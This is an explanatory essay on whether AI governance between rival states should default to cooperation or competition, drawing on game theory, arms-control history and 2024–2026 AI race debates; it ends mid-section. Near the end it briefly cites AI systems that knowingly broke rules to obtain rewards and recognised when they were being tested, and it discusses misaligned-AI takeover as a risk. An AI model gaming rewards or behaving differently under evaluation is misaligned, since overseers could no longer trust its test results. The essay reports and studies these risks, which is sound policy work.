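# Cooperation and Competition as Organising Principles for Governing Transformative Technology

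## What it means to organise governance around cooperation or competition

When a technology could shift the balance of power between states or endanger everyone, the people who govern it have to decide how rivals should treat one another while building it. They can make cooperation the default and allow competition within limits, or make competition the default and allow cooperation as an exception. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's use of advanced American chips, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Associated Press, 2026). Three days later President Xi Jinping told President Donald Trump that their countries should coordinate against the security risks of artificial intelligence (AI), according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

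In governance, cooperation means that rivals adjust their conduct by written or tacit agreement for a shared gain. It does not require trust or friendship. Competition means that each party tries to do better than the others, whether or not the others lose as a result. For example, two laboratories competing to explain a disease may both succeed, and patients gain whether one or both do.

A race is a kind of competition in which arriving first brings a large part of the reward, so a competitor who takes time to be careful risks losing it. Most competition between restaurants is not a race, because the second restaurant on a street can still make a living. In bounded competition, rivals compete within limits that they have agreed on or that an authority enforces.

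A default (or baseline) is the relation, cooperative or competitive, that holds unless somebody gives a specific reason to depart from it. An exception is a departure for which somebody has given such a reason. Nearly all real arrangements include both cooperation and competition, so we can identify the default only by looking at how people handle cases they have not yet decided, not by counting friendly and unfriendly acts.

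### What a default changes

American chip export controls are an almost literal example. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, used to review applications to sell certain semiconductors to China and Macau under a presumption of denial. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review. An application that left officials undecided used to fail, but now they have to weigh the particular sale.

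The burden on the seller remained. Under the conditions in the Federal Register, a seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. A fully cooperative default would shift the burden to officials, and the sale would go ahead unless they could show why it should not.

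Defaults also determine what happens when talks fail. Suppose two governments have paused a kind of experiment while they negotiate a treaty about it, and the negotiators give up. Under a cooperative default, the pause continues until one government gives a reason to end it, whereas under a competitive default the laboratories resume the experiments immediately. Economists who study bargaining call the result of failed talks the disagreement point. It also affects the terms of a deal, because a government that expects to do well without an agreement can hold out for better terms.

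The choice between cooperation and competition also affects the order in which governments build institutions. A government that starts from competition will probably build export licensing, counter-intelligence and secure national laboratories first. One that starts from cooperation will put its early money into inspectors, hotlines and joint testing. An office that already exists can act at once. The chip rule of November 2026 took effect on the day the bureau issued it, while Washington and Beijing had only agreed to establish a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The older office also has staff, legal powers and a budget to defend, so the government's early choice can persist after the reasons for it no longer apply.

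### Shared interests, checking and effort

People who argue about whether cooperation or competition should be the default often treat three separate questions as one: whether the rivals share interests, whether each could check that the other was keeping an agreement, and whether both would keep making an effort under it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

Rivals can share interests even in the middle of a war. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Robert Jervis points to the restraint on poison gas during the Second World War, though he allows that one side or the other may have kept to such restraints partly because it misjudged its own interests. Scholars disagree about how many such chances to cooperate states miss. Realists hold that states with no authority above them must put their own security first, while neoliberals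 see more room for institutions to help them cooperate. Jervis (1999) argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that the two schools differ over how much conflict is unnecessary, given that states want to be secure, rather than over how much conflict there is.

Verification depends on what one party can observe of the other. Analysts can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but the photographs can't show how a decision was made. Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement may be hard to verify, because a strike that an officer approved could look identical from outside to one that software launched alone.

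Even if the shared interest is real and the inspectors are excellent, a legislature might cut the budget for defences because the danger seems to have passed, or able engineers might move to more exciting work. Writers on arms control call this the lulling effect, the claimed tendency of an agreement to make a party relax efforts it still needs.

Whether cooperation makes people work less hard depends on the kind of work. Negotiators who want to stop a race intend to reduce the urgency of developing the technology first, but not the urgency of making it safe or catching parties that cheat. An agreement might slow the race without affecting safety work, or even free people to do more of it. It might also reduce the effort put into both.

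People who confuse the questions draw bad inferences. Sceptics who doubt that inspectors could detect cheating conclude that the rivals have nothing to offer each other, while enthusiasts who have found a shared interest assume that a treaty would hold.

### Two games of restraint

Game theorists study choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Two of their simplest games describe much of the trouble between rivals. In each, players A and B decide separately whether to restrain themselves or to race. Each cell gives A's payoff first, then B's, and higher is better. The sizes of the payoffs are only illustrative.

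In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does best by racing while the other holds back:

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 point by showing restraint and 2 by racing. A therefore gains one point by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 2 points each, although they would have got 3 each if both had shown restraint. Promising restraint beforehand doesn't change the outcome, because each player still gains by breaking the promise.

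A two-point penalty for racing can change the result by making restraint the better choice whatever the other player does, but someone has to detect the racing first. If inspectors catch a racer with probability *q*, the expected penalty is 2*q*, which outweighs the one-point gain from racing only when *q* is above one half. A heavier penalty would work with less reliable inspectors.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep their places, and each is tempted to run after a passing hare. Translated into restraint and racing, the payoffs look like this:

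| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game, neither player gains by exploiting the other's restraint. A prefers to do whatever it expects B to do. If B shows restraint, A gets a payoff of 4 by doing the same and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by showing restraint. Joint restraint and joint racing are therefore both stable, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of each other.

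If A thinks that B will show restraint with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) to A on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Restraint is therefore the better choice for A when *p* is above one half. If being the only one to hold back is much worse, say −7 instead of 1, the threshold rises to nine tenths. Two governments could then both prefer joint restraint and still race, because neither is 90 per cent sure that the other will hold back.

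This is one of the patterns that Jervis (1978) set out in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*. He argued that cooperation is more likely when states lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual cooperation brings large benefits and mutual failure to cooperate does serious harm, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Jervis built the argument on the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, the sizes of these gains and losses don't affect the best choice, because racing is better whatever the other side does. They matter once the players will meet again and can respond in one round to what happened in the last. Unlike the hunters, states change leaders and values, so a well-founded expectation about a rival may no longer hold after an election.

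Much of the disagreement about AI comes from people assuming different payoffs. Those who think the winner of a race would gain more than it could from joint restraint are describing a prisoner's dilemma, and should want inspectors and penalties. Others think even the winner would regret having raced. They are describing a stag hunt, in which inspectors mainly reassure each side that the others are holding back.

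### The security dilemma

States have no government above them to enforce their promises. Jervis observed that, without one, many of the things a state does to make itself safer leave other states less safe. This security dilemma can arise even when no state plans aggression.

One government begins a new weapons programme because it feels exposed. Its neighbour cannot be sure of the programme's purpose, so it assumes the worst and begins its own. This seems to confirm the first government's original fear. The result can be an arms race, more frequent and more severe crises, and possibly a war, as Larsen (2009) explains in *An Introduction to Arms Control and Cooperative Security*.

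In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Geography and technology influence both. If attack has the advantage and the weapons look alike, a peaceful state cannot protect itself without frightening its neighbours, and it has reason to strike early in a crisis. A state can feel safe without alarming others when defence has the advantage and the weapons look different, because it can then rely on fortifications.

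In one mixed case, defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive weapons look alike. States will worry about each other's purchases, but moderate forces can keep all of them reasonably safe. In the other, attack has the advantage but the weapons look different, so an aggressor's purchases reveal its intentions, though stopping it may be hard. In much AI work, offensive and defensive uses seem indistinguishable. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is equally useful to engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them.

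Reassurance can calm a rival driven by fear, but it works poorly on one driven by ambition. In the arms control essay, Jervis contrasts 1914 with the years before 1939. On one reading of 1914, which he notes historians still dispute, threats created the insecurity that led to war. Before 1939, Britain tried to meet Germany's supposed security needs, and war came anyway. A government that chooses cooperation or competition as its default is therefore partly guessing which kind of rival it faces, and it usually has to choose before it knows.

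### Arms control between potential enemies

In the 1950s, most American advocates of disarmament thought either that political tensions had to ease before countries could disarm, or that disarming would ease the tensions. Military planning was a separate field, and anyone who spoke of common interests with the Soviet Union risked looking soft on communism. Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin broke with this approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which defined arms control by "the possibility of reciprocation and cooperation even between potential enemies" in military matters. Hedley Bull, another early theorist, wrote of "cooperation between antagonistic pairs of states in the military field". None of the three thought the political conflict had to be settled first.

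Even Cold War hardliners accepted that the superpowers could negotiate about something. As Jervis points out, it was bolder to claim that the superpowers had major reasons to cooperate on military policy itself, where their conflict seemed sharpest.

The reasoning concerned surprise attack. If striking first gives a large advantage and both sides think war is likely, a state that wants peace may still attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its rival reasons in the same way, and each side's preparations alarm the other further. The situation has the structure of a stag hunt. If both sides can protect their weapons well enough to survive a first strike, neither has to rush to attack, so each benefits from the other's weapons being secure.

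Schelling and Halperin gave arms control three aims: to make war less likely, to reduce the cost of preparing for it, and to limit its violence if it came. Having fewer weapons might or might not serve these aims. Larsen notes that arms control could even lead states to agree to increase certain armaments if that made a crisis less dangerous. Arms control can also proceed without a treaty, as it did when Washington and Moscow took informal steps under the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992.

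A state that accepts arms control makes its safety depend partly on an adversary's good conduct, and if it accepts inspection, it lets foreigners see sensitive sites. Jervis also doubts that good arms control and good military policy always coincide. When a rival is highly aggressive, a state may have sound reasons to keep that rival's forces vulnerable, even though this is dangerous according to the theory of surprise attack.

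Schelling and Halperin showed that two states can cooperate over the forces with which they threaten each other, so cooperation and competition are not opposites. Their definition of arms control leaves open which of the two should be the default. Governments will ask for a reason before accepting each limit if they start from competition, and before accepting each new weapon if they start from cooperation.

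### Kinds of evidence

The evidence on which default works better is very uneven. Advocates of each can show what their position assumes and where it would fail. Theorists can use formal models to derive how rivals would behave under stated payoffs, but not to establish that real governments or companies face those payoffs. Experimenters can have people play games with such payoffs and change one condition at a time, but the games usually involve small sums and last an hour or two.

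Studies of research races and alliances examine real work whose speed and quality can be measured, but organisations choose their partners and their races, so differences in results may come from those choices rather than from competition or cooperation itself. The arms control record shows potential enemies living under limits for decades, and it is the best place to look for the lulling effect. However, it contains few cases, and nobody can observe how the Cold War would have gone without the treaties. Standards bodies, in which firms, experts or governments agree on common technical specifications, supply far more cases and show whether rivals can write rules together while competing for customers, but the stakes are mostly commercial.

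The conduct of AI companies and governments up to December 2026 is the evidence most directly relevant to AI and the hardest to interpret. Some promises of restraint are conditional commitments that hold only while rivals show comparable restraint. An observer learns little about such a promise until a rival tests it.

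## The arguments for each default

Writers on advanced AI have defended four positions on how rivals should treat each other. Some want rivals to start from cooperation and compete within agreed limits. Others want democracies to get well ahead first and then offer cooperation on their own terms. A few would rely on each side's ability to sabotage the other's most dangerous projects. Some think the choice depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard it is to control.

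Much of the debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every kind of mental work, and artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed them. Alignment means making such a system act as its designers or users intend. Governments most fear that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else.

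### Cooperation first

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, define a government as racing when the wish to reach AGI before others mainly drives its decisions about AI. They argue from national self-interest, as the advocates of racing do:

1. Racing makes several catastrophes more likely, and the winner would suffer from them too.
2. The winner might not get a decisive advantage.
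3. No rival is certain to race, and a government that holds back makes its rival less likely to do so.
4. Agreements with inspection and penalties could deliver most of the security that racing promises.

They conclude that racing is a bad choice even for the country most likely to win.

They list five catastrophes under the first premise: a takeover by misaligned AI, a seizure of power by a group that controls aligned AI, a preventive war, a cascade of disruptions that breaks down society, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Solving alignment would prevent only the takeover by misaligned AI. A government that plans to win first and rely on its engineers for safety therefore still faces the other four.

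Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue by changing the payoffs of a game in steps, starting with the game as an advocate of racing sees it.

| Stage of the argument | Neither races | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| The racing view | 3 each | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 2 each |
| Count the risks of a race | 3 each | 4 to the racer, 0 to the other | 1 each |
| Doubt the decisive advantage | 3 each | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other | 1 each |
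| Count the gains from cooperation | 5 each | 3 to the racer, 0 to the other | 1 each |

The game starts as a prisoner's dilemma and remains one when the race becomes more dangerous. With the risks counted, a government still gets 4 rather than 3 by racing against a restrained rival, and 1 rather than 0 by racing against one that races. Once the decisive advantage is in doubt, a government does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival is restrained. It still does better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government would race. Only the last change produces a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does.

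The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the claim that joint restraint is worth more than winning the race. An advocate of racing could accept every listed danger and still reject that claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to focus on the order of the payoffs, not their size. They justify the last change by arguing that cooperation and deterrence can both reduce the risks.

One objection to holding back is that the rival may race anyway. Most of the danger would then exist regardless, and holding back would only let the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if a rival is certain to race, but they argue that nobody has that certainty and that a government that races because it fears a race may start one. In 2025 they saw little government investment in frontier AI, researchers still moving between countries, and companies publishing the weights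 of leading models (the numbers that make up a trained model). They would expect none of this in a real race.

Both philosophers returned to the subject in October 2026 with a co-author, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). They still found that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, and they cited the repeated loosening of American chip controls as a sign that the United States had not consistently raced.

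Rendall and colleagues describe three kinds of danger in a race. First, the United States could lose. Second, the race could cause a war, because AI would shorten the time for decisions in a crisis and might tempt a weaker nuclear power to automate its launch decisions. Governments also cannot count AI capability as they can missiles, so two states could each enter a confrontation expecting to win. Third, people could lose control of AI altogether, and it would then matter little which country had built it.

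In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) use the assumptions behind racing to argue against it. They grant that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American ASI project as a threat to its existence and might attack before the project was finished. The United States could avoid this only if its rival did not understand what ASI meant, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival thought it could win. Washington would have no reason to race a rival that did not understand ASI. Secrecy is unlikely for a project of that size, and a rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

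Winning a race to defend democracy could end democracy at home, because the few people who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

Katzke and Futerman admit that a shared danger does not always produce restraint. In their example, American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of an ASI if they build one. If they hold back, they see a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its survival will therefore build the ASI. An agreement would reverse that choice if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

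They think inspection could do this without being perfect, because a rival that also fears the race has little reason to cheat. Inspection would not work for AI in general, because its civilian and military uses are almost impossible to tell apart. An ASI project would be easier to spot because, with current methods, it needs enormous data centres that satellites can see. They concede that inspection would be harder if developers learned to train such systems across many small sites or with much less computing power.

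The weak point is how confident each side must be that the other will hold back. Let *a* be how much better joint restraint is than winning alone, and *b* how much worse it is to be left behind than to race together. A government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above *b*/(*a* + *b*). With the final payoffs in the table, *a* is 2 and *b* is 1, so any chance above one in three is enough. But if ASI would put the loser at the winner's mercy, as Katzke and Futerman assume, *b* could be very large and the required confidence close to certainty. They have to answer that racing together is nearly as bad as losing, which would make *b* small again. Someone who thinks a race would probably end without war or loss of control will not accept this.

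### Competition first

The opposite position became prominent in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for it in a long essay on the coming decade of AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. AGI could come soon, and whoever controlled it first would have a decisive advantage.
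2. An authoritarian state with that advantage could dominate the world, perhaps permanently.
3. Some authoritarian state is racing or soon will be.
4. A country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down when safety requires it.

It follows that democracies should build a lead, protect it and negotiate from it. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", and he expected Washington to use the lead to create an international safety regime. Amodei wanted the coalition to gain military superiority and to offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. This position therefore includes cooperation, but only late and on the leader's terms.

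Another argument is that slowing AI development could slow safety research too. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to align such models, and AI systems may do much of the research themselves.

By 2026 the argument had come to centre on computing power. Chhabra (2025), who works on national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate hearing that decisions being made then would determine whether democracies or authoritarian states built the most advanced systems. He most wanted senators to remember the importance of access to advanced chips. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, likewise think democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Anthropic's policy paper of May 2026 described two possible worlds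 in 2028, one in which the United States has locked in its lead in computing power and one in which authoritarian governments set the rules.

Amodei's version also has limits. In a January 2026 essay, he wrote that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. He supported chip export controls, safety research and transparency rules for AI companies, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. He also ruled out using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda at home, as The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reported. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, and The Decoder noted that some critics accuse it of stoking fear to limit competition. This interest and criticism are reasons to check the company's factual claims carefully, but they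 don't make those claims false.

The physicist Max Tegmark responded to Amodei's original proposal the month it appeared, arguing that companies were much closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that won the race would lose along with everyone else. If he is right, the argument depends entirely on the fourth premise, because only a pause near the end of the race could save the winner.

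Amodei replies that a lead makes caution possible. He told ChinaTalk that worrying about races and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", since his concern was a race in which the United States and China were equally matched. A developer can stop for six months and stay in front if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead.

But the leader must also choose to stop. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would make a safety regime an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has sought dominance and shown little concern for alignment. They also doubt that China would stand by while the United States completed the project. Even a government that wanted to stop would find it hard to decide when, because the people best able to judge the danger would be working for the project the government might halt.

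The lead may not last either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival can steal a model's weights, or train its own model on the leader's outputs. They think AI companies are unlikely to be able to keep out the best-resourced state hackers any time soon. Better security would help, but if it worked perfectly, the rival would have to choose between accepting defeat and attacking the project.

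### Race rhetoric and regulation

The law professor Gilad Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the harm from racing begins well before anyone reaches AGI, because talk of a race makes governments less willing to regulate AI at all. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety rules now because speed will make it more secure. Once politicians describe AI leadership as a matter of national survival, they can treat any rule that slows a domestic company as help to the enemy. Other governments reason the same way, and all of them end up with fewer protections.

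His American examples include a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025 after supporters warned of losing to China. OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and in the same submission complained about the burden of state laws. In 2023, Chinese officials dropped a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI but kept security assessments and strict content controls.

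Race rhetoric and lighter regulation appear together in these cases, but the cases do not show how much the rhetoric contributed, since companies usually want fewer rules with or without a foreign rival. Congress did not enact the ten-year ban. The Chinese evidence is more circumstantial because, as Abiri acknowledges, outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives from public statements and successive drafts. His argument is also weaker against Amodei, who combines competition with transparency rules, than against politicians who treat all regulation as a handicap.

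Abiri's more testable claim is that the sacrifice achieves very little. It makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows companies down, and being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. On the first condition, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Anthropic compares computing capacity instead. Its policy paper includes an analysis projecting that the Chinese company Huawei would reach only 4 per cent of Nvidia's total in 2026, The Decoder reported.

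Both figures can be right, because a company with far fewer chips may still keep up by copying methods and using its chips well. Which matters more depends on whether future progress, and running millions of copies of a model, will require much more computing power than matching today's best systems. If performance gaps keep closing in about a year, Aschenbrenner's leader will have little time to spend on safety. If having fewer chips eventually leads to weaker models, export controls could create the comfortable lead that he and Amodei want.

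### Mutual deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a deterrence regime they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state threatens to disable a rival's project before the rival can finish it, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack.

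Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that states can see when a rival is trying to build superintelligence and can stop it by covert sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, bombing. They also argue that states would rather do this than accept either domination or a system that nobody controls. A government that understands this will expect its own project to be attacked, so it won't start the project. Neither side has to trust the other or sign an agreement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider this cheaper and less likely to fail than a race, in which officials might tolerate a 10% or greater chance of losing control because falling behind seemed worse.

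Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum read the proposal sympathetically but find several ways it could fail. Large AI projects may become very resistant to sabotage and hacking, leaving missiles as the only threat. A state could mistake an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project and strike it. Every important government also has to believe in the regime beforehand, because one that doesn't expect an attack has no reason to hold back. As chips and algorithms improve, a project that now needs a huge, visible data centre might one day fit somewhere much harder to find. They therefore expect deterrence to delay superintelligence rather than prevent it.

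Other critics doubt that the threat is credible. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in April 2025 that mutual sabotage probably wouldn't work. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless computer research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

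This doubt also weakens the case for cooperation. Katzke and Futerman count a preventive attack among the main dangers of racing, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on the same threat to stop the race. If nuclear powers would never attack each other's data centres, deterrence fails, but racing is also less dangerous than Katzke and Futerman suppose. A critic who dismisses the threat when arguing against deterrence cannot consistently give it full weight when arguing against racing.

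Defenders of deterrence can reply that the alternative, a race, also raises the risk of nuclear escalation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say which risk is greater. They suggest that deterrence could give governments time to cooperate, provided that the threats had not made cooperation impossible. They recommend cooperation with some confidence but leave open whether governments should pursue deterrence.

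### A choice that depends on circumstances

In December 2024, Sammy Martin, Justin Bullock and Corin Katzke judged that the best strategy for AI depends on how soon it could do any remote job and how hard it would be to align. They compared three strategies under different combinations of these conditions. Under cooperative development, governments regulate AI together and help responsible developers build defences before dangerous capabilities spread. Under strategic advantage, one country or a small alliance races to build aligned AI first. Under a global moratorium, development stops above some level of capability.

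| Difficulty of alignment | Under 5 years | 5 to 20 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| Moderate | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger institutions, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| Very hard | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

If alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, ordinary regulation can mature and mistakes are less likely to be fatal. If alignment is easy but less than five years remain, the three writers recommend strategic advantage instead, because treaties and shared defences may come too late and a single leader could at least limit misuse. If alignment is very hard, winning is worthless because the winner will build something uncontrollable. This favours a moratorium unless more than twenty years remain,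 which may be long enough for researchers to find a safer approach. When time is extremely short, they favour a moratorium even if alignment is easy, because society would have no chance to prepare for misuse.

The table records their judgement rather than a calculation. They assumed all three strategies were feasible and that readers had no prior preference among them. But they thought cooperative development should be the default if it could work, because it carries the fewest risks of its own and governments can switch from it to either alternative. A government that has started a race will find it much harder to stop.

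Such a scheme is difficult to apply when nobody knows which cell of the table the world is in. Amodei thought in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away, which would put the world in the left-hand column. There, the choice between racing and stopping depends mostly on alignment, about which experts disagree sharply. A government's choice can also change its position in the table, because racing shortens the time available.

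Rival countries could deal with the uncertainty by agreeing on triggers in advance. Martin, Bullock and Katzke suggest, for example, that a moratorium could begin automatically when AI can fully replace human researchers. Rivals could accept such a rule before knowing whom it would hurt. They would still need a test for the trigger that both sides trusted, and the country in the lead would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

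### The urgency objection

A critic of cooperation can accept that a race is dangerous and still fear that an agreement would leave too few people working on the problem. The critic argues that an agreement removes the fear of losing, which is much of the reason engineers work long hours and legislatures approve large budgets. It also spreads responsibility, so each party can assume the other is dealing with the danger. And where the parties must act together, they can move only as fast as the slowest of them.

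Each claim describes a different mechanism, and one may be true where another is false. For example, a country might remain frightened and still leave the costly research to its partner. Two equally determined countries might lose a year waiting for a third to approve a testing standard.

The main reply is that people can feel urgency about the hazard itself. People below a cracked dam want it repaired whether or not the next valley is repairing its own. Katzke and Futerman expect states to hold back because they understand how dangerous ASI would be, and that understanding would also give them a reason to keep working on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices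 that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Even as enemies, each country was safer if the other's weapons were under control.

The fear of losing a race can also lead developers to put more total effort into AI but less into making it safe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to suppose that racing doubles the speed of AI development. A model that would have stayed at the frontier for a year is then replaced after six months, so researchers must do twice as much safety work per month to learn as much about it. Meanwhile, their employers have reasons to move people and computing power to building the next model.

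Yet the hazard may not frighten people enough. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they warn that apparent success in aligning AGI could make companies and governments complacent. They see the same complacency in states that have so far avoided nuclear war and behave as if deterrence will work forever. A rival's new products remind people of the competition every few months, but people get no such regular reminders of a catastrophe that has not yet happened. Cooperation could preserve urgency only among people who already took the danger seriously, or who kept receiving convincing evidence of it from tests, inspections and accidents.

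The other two claims depend on how governments design the agreement. They can assign each task to a named institution with its own budget, which makes it harder to leave the work to someone else. If they agree on minimum safety standards, a faster country is free to do more. The slowest party can delay the others when they share a single project or need everyone's consent for each step. A parliament can also be slow when it acts without a foreign partner. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions with Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes all day to say hello.

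Sceptics of arms control made a similar complaint about Cold War treaties, and the historical record is one way to test it. Testing it for AI would require measuring safety work separately from capabilities work, because supporters of an agreement want only capabilities work to slow down.

### Premises that evidence could settle

Several of the disputes are about facts that people can investigate now. China's spending, secrecy and concentration of talent are evidence about whether it is racing. Researchers can track how long American leads last, in chips as well as in model performance, and can compare how quickly companies release models before and after a new rule. Governments could test whether inspectors would find a hidden project by having one team conceal a large training run and another look for it. Such findings would also help with formal modelling. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*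 (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models when a moratorium would serve a state's own interest. *The Selfish Moratorium*, by the same group at KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI, treats whether those conditions hold today as a separate question.

Other factual premises are much harder to test in time. Nobody can observe whether superintelligence gives a decisive advantage until someone has built it. Experiments on current models provide partial evidence about alignment. Rendall and colleagues cite AI systems that knowingly broke rules to obtain a reward, and others that could often tell when researchers were testing them. Such experiments can reveal a problem, but finding none would offer limited reassurance if the model had recognised the test.

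Even if everyone accepted the same forecasts, they would still disagree about whether human extinction or subjugation by an enemy is worse. A government's willingness to race depends partly on this judgment, which experiments cannot settle. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the remote possibility that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite preference.

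## Game-theoretic models of racing and restraint

Game theorists can assign numbers of their own choosing to a disaster that would hit everyone and to defeat by a rival, then weigh one against the other. Their models are useful for finding which assumptions a conclusion depends on and how much an assumption must change to alter the conclusion.

### A race with a shared loss

Two countries each decide whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, they get 4 points each, and if both race, they get 2 each. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If racing is also dangerous, both countries lose a further *L* points when either races. *L* can be an average loss. For example, a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that takes 30 points from each country gives an *L* of 3.

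| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | −*L*, 5 − *L* |
| **A races** | 5 − *L*, −*L* | 2 − *L*, 2 − *L* |

If A thinks that B will hold back with probability *p*, A's expected payoff from holding back is 4*p* − *L*(1 − *p*). A's expected payoff from racing is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) − *L*, because A's own racing makes the loss certain. Holding back is therefore at least as good for A when *p* ≥ 2/(1 + *L*).

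| Shared loss *L* | How likely B's restraint must be before A holds back |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2, which is impossible, so A always races |
| 1 | 1 (certain) |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 7 | 1/4 |

With no shared loss, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and A races however much it trusts B. Once *L* is above 1, it is a stag hunt, and A's choice depends on how much it trusts B. The rewards for winning are the same in every row, so which game the players are in depends on how large they believe the shared loss to be. If two officials agree that B is 40 per cent likely to hold back, but one puts *L* at 3 and the other at 7, only the first will want to race.

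Both sides have to believe in the danger, though. If A puts *L* at 7 and B puts it at 0, B will race. If A knows this, it will race too, because it expects −5 from racing and −7 from holding back alone. A would do better to convince B of the danger than to assure B of its good intentions.

The required probability never falls to zero, however large the loss, because once B races, the loss occurs whether or not A holds back. Suppose instead that each racer adds its own loss, so that everyone loses 2*L* if both race. Against a racing B, A then gets −*L* by holding back and 2 − 2*L* by racing, so holding back is better when *L* is above 2. Above that level, A should hold back whatever B does and does not need to trust B. Whether A needs that trust therefore depends heavily on how much a second reckless project adds to the danger the first has already created.

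### Choosing how much safety to give up

Developers usually decide how much testing to do and how long to delay a release, rather than simply whether to race or stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that decision for several teams trying to build the first powerful AI.

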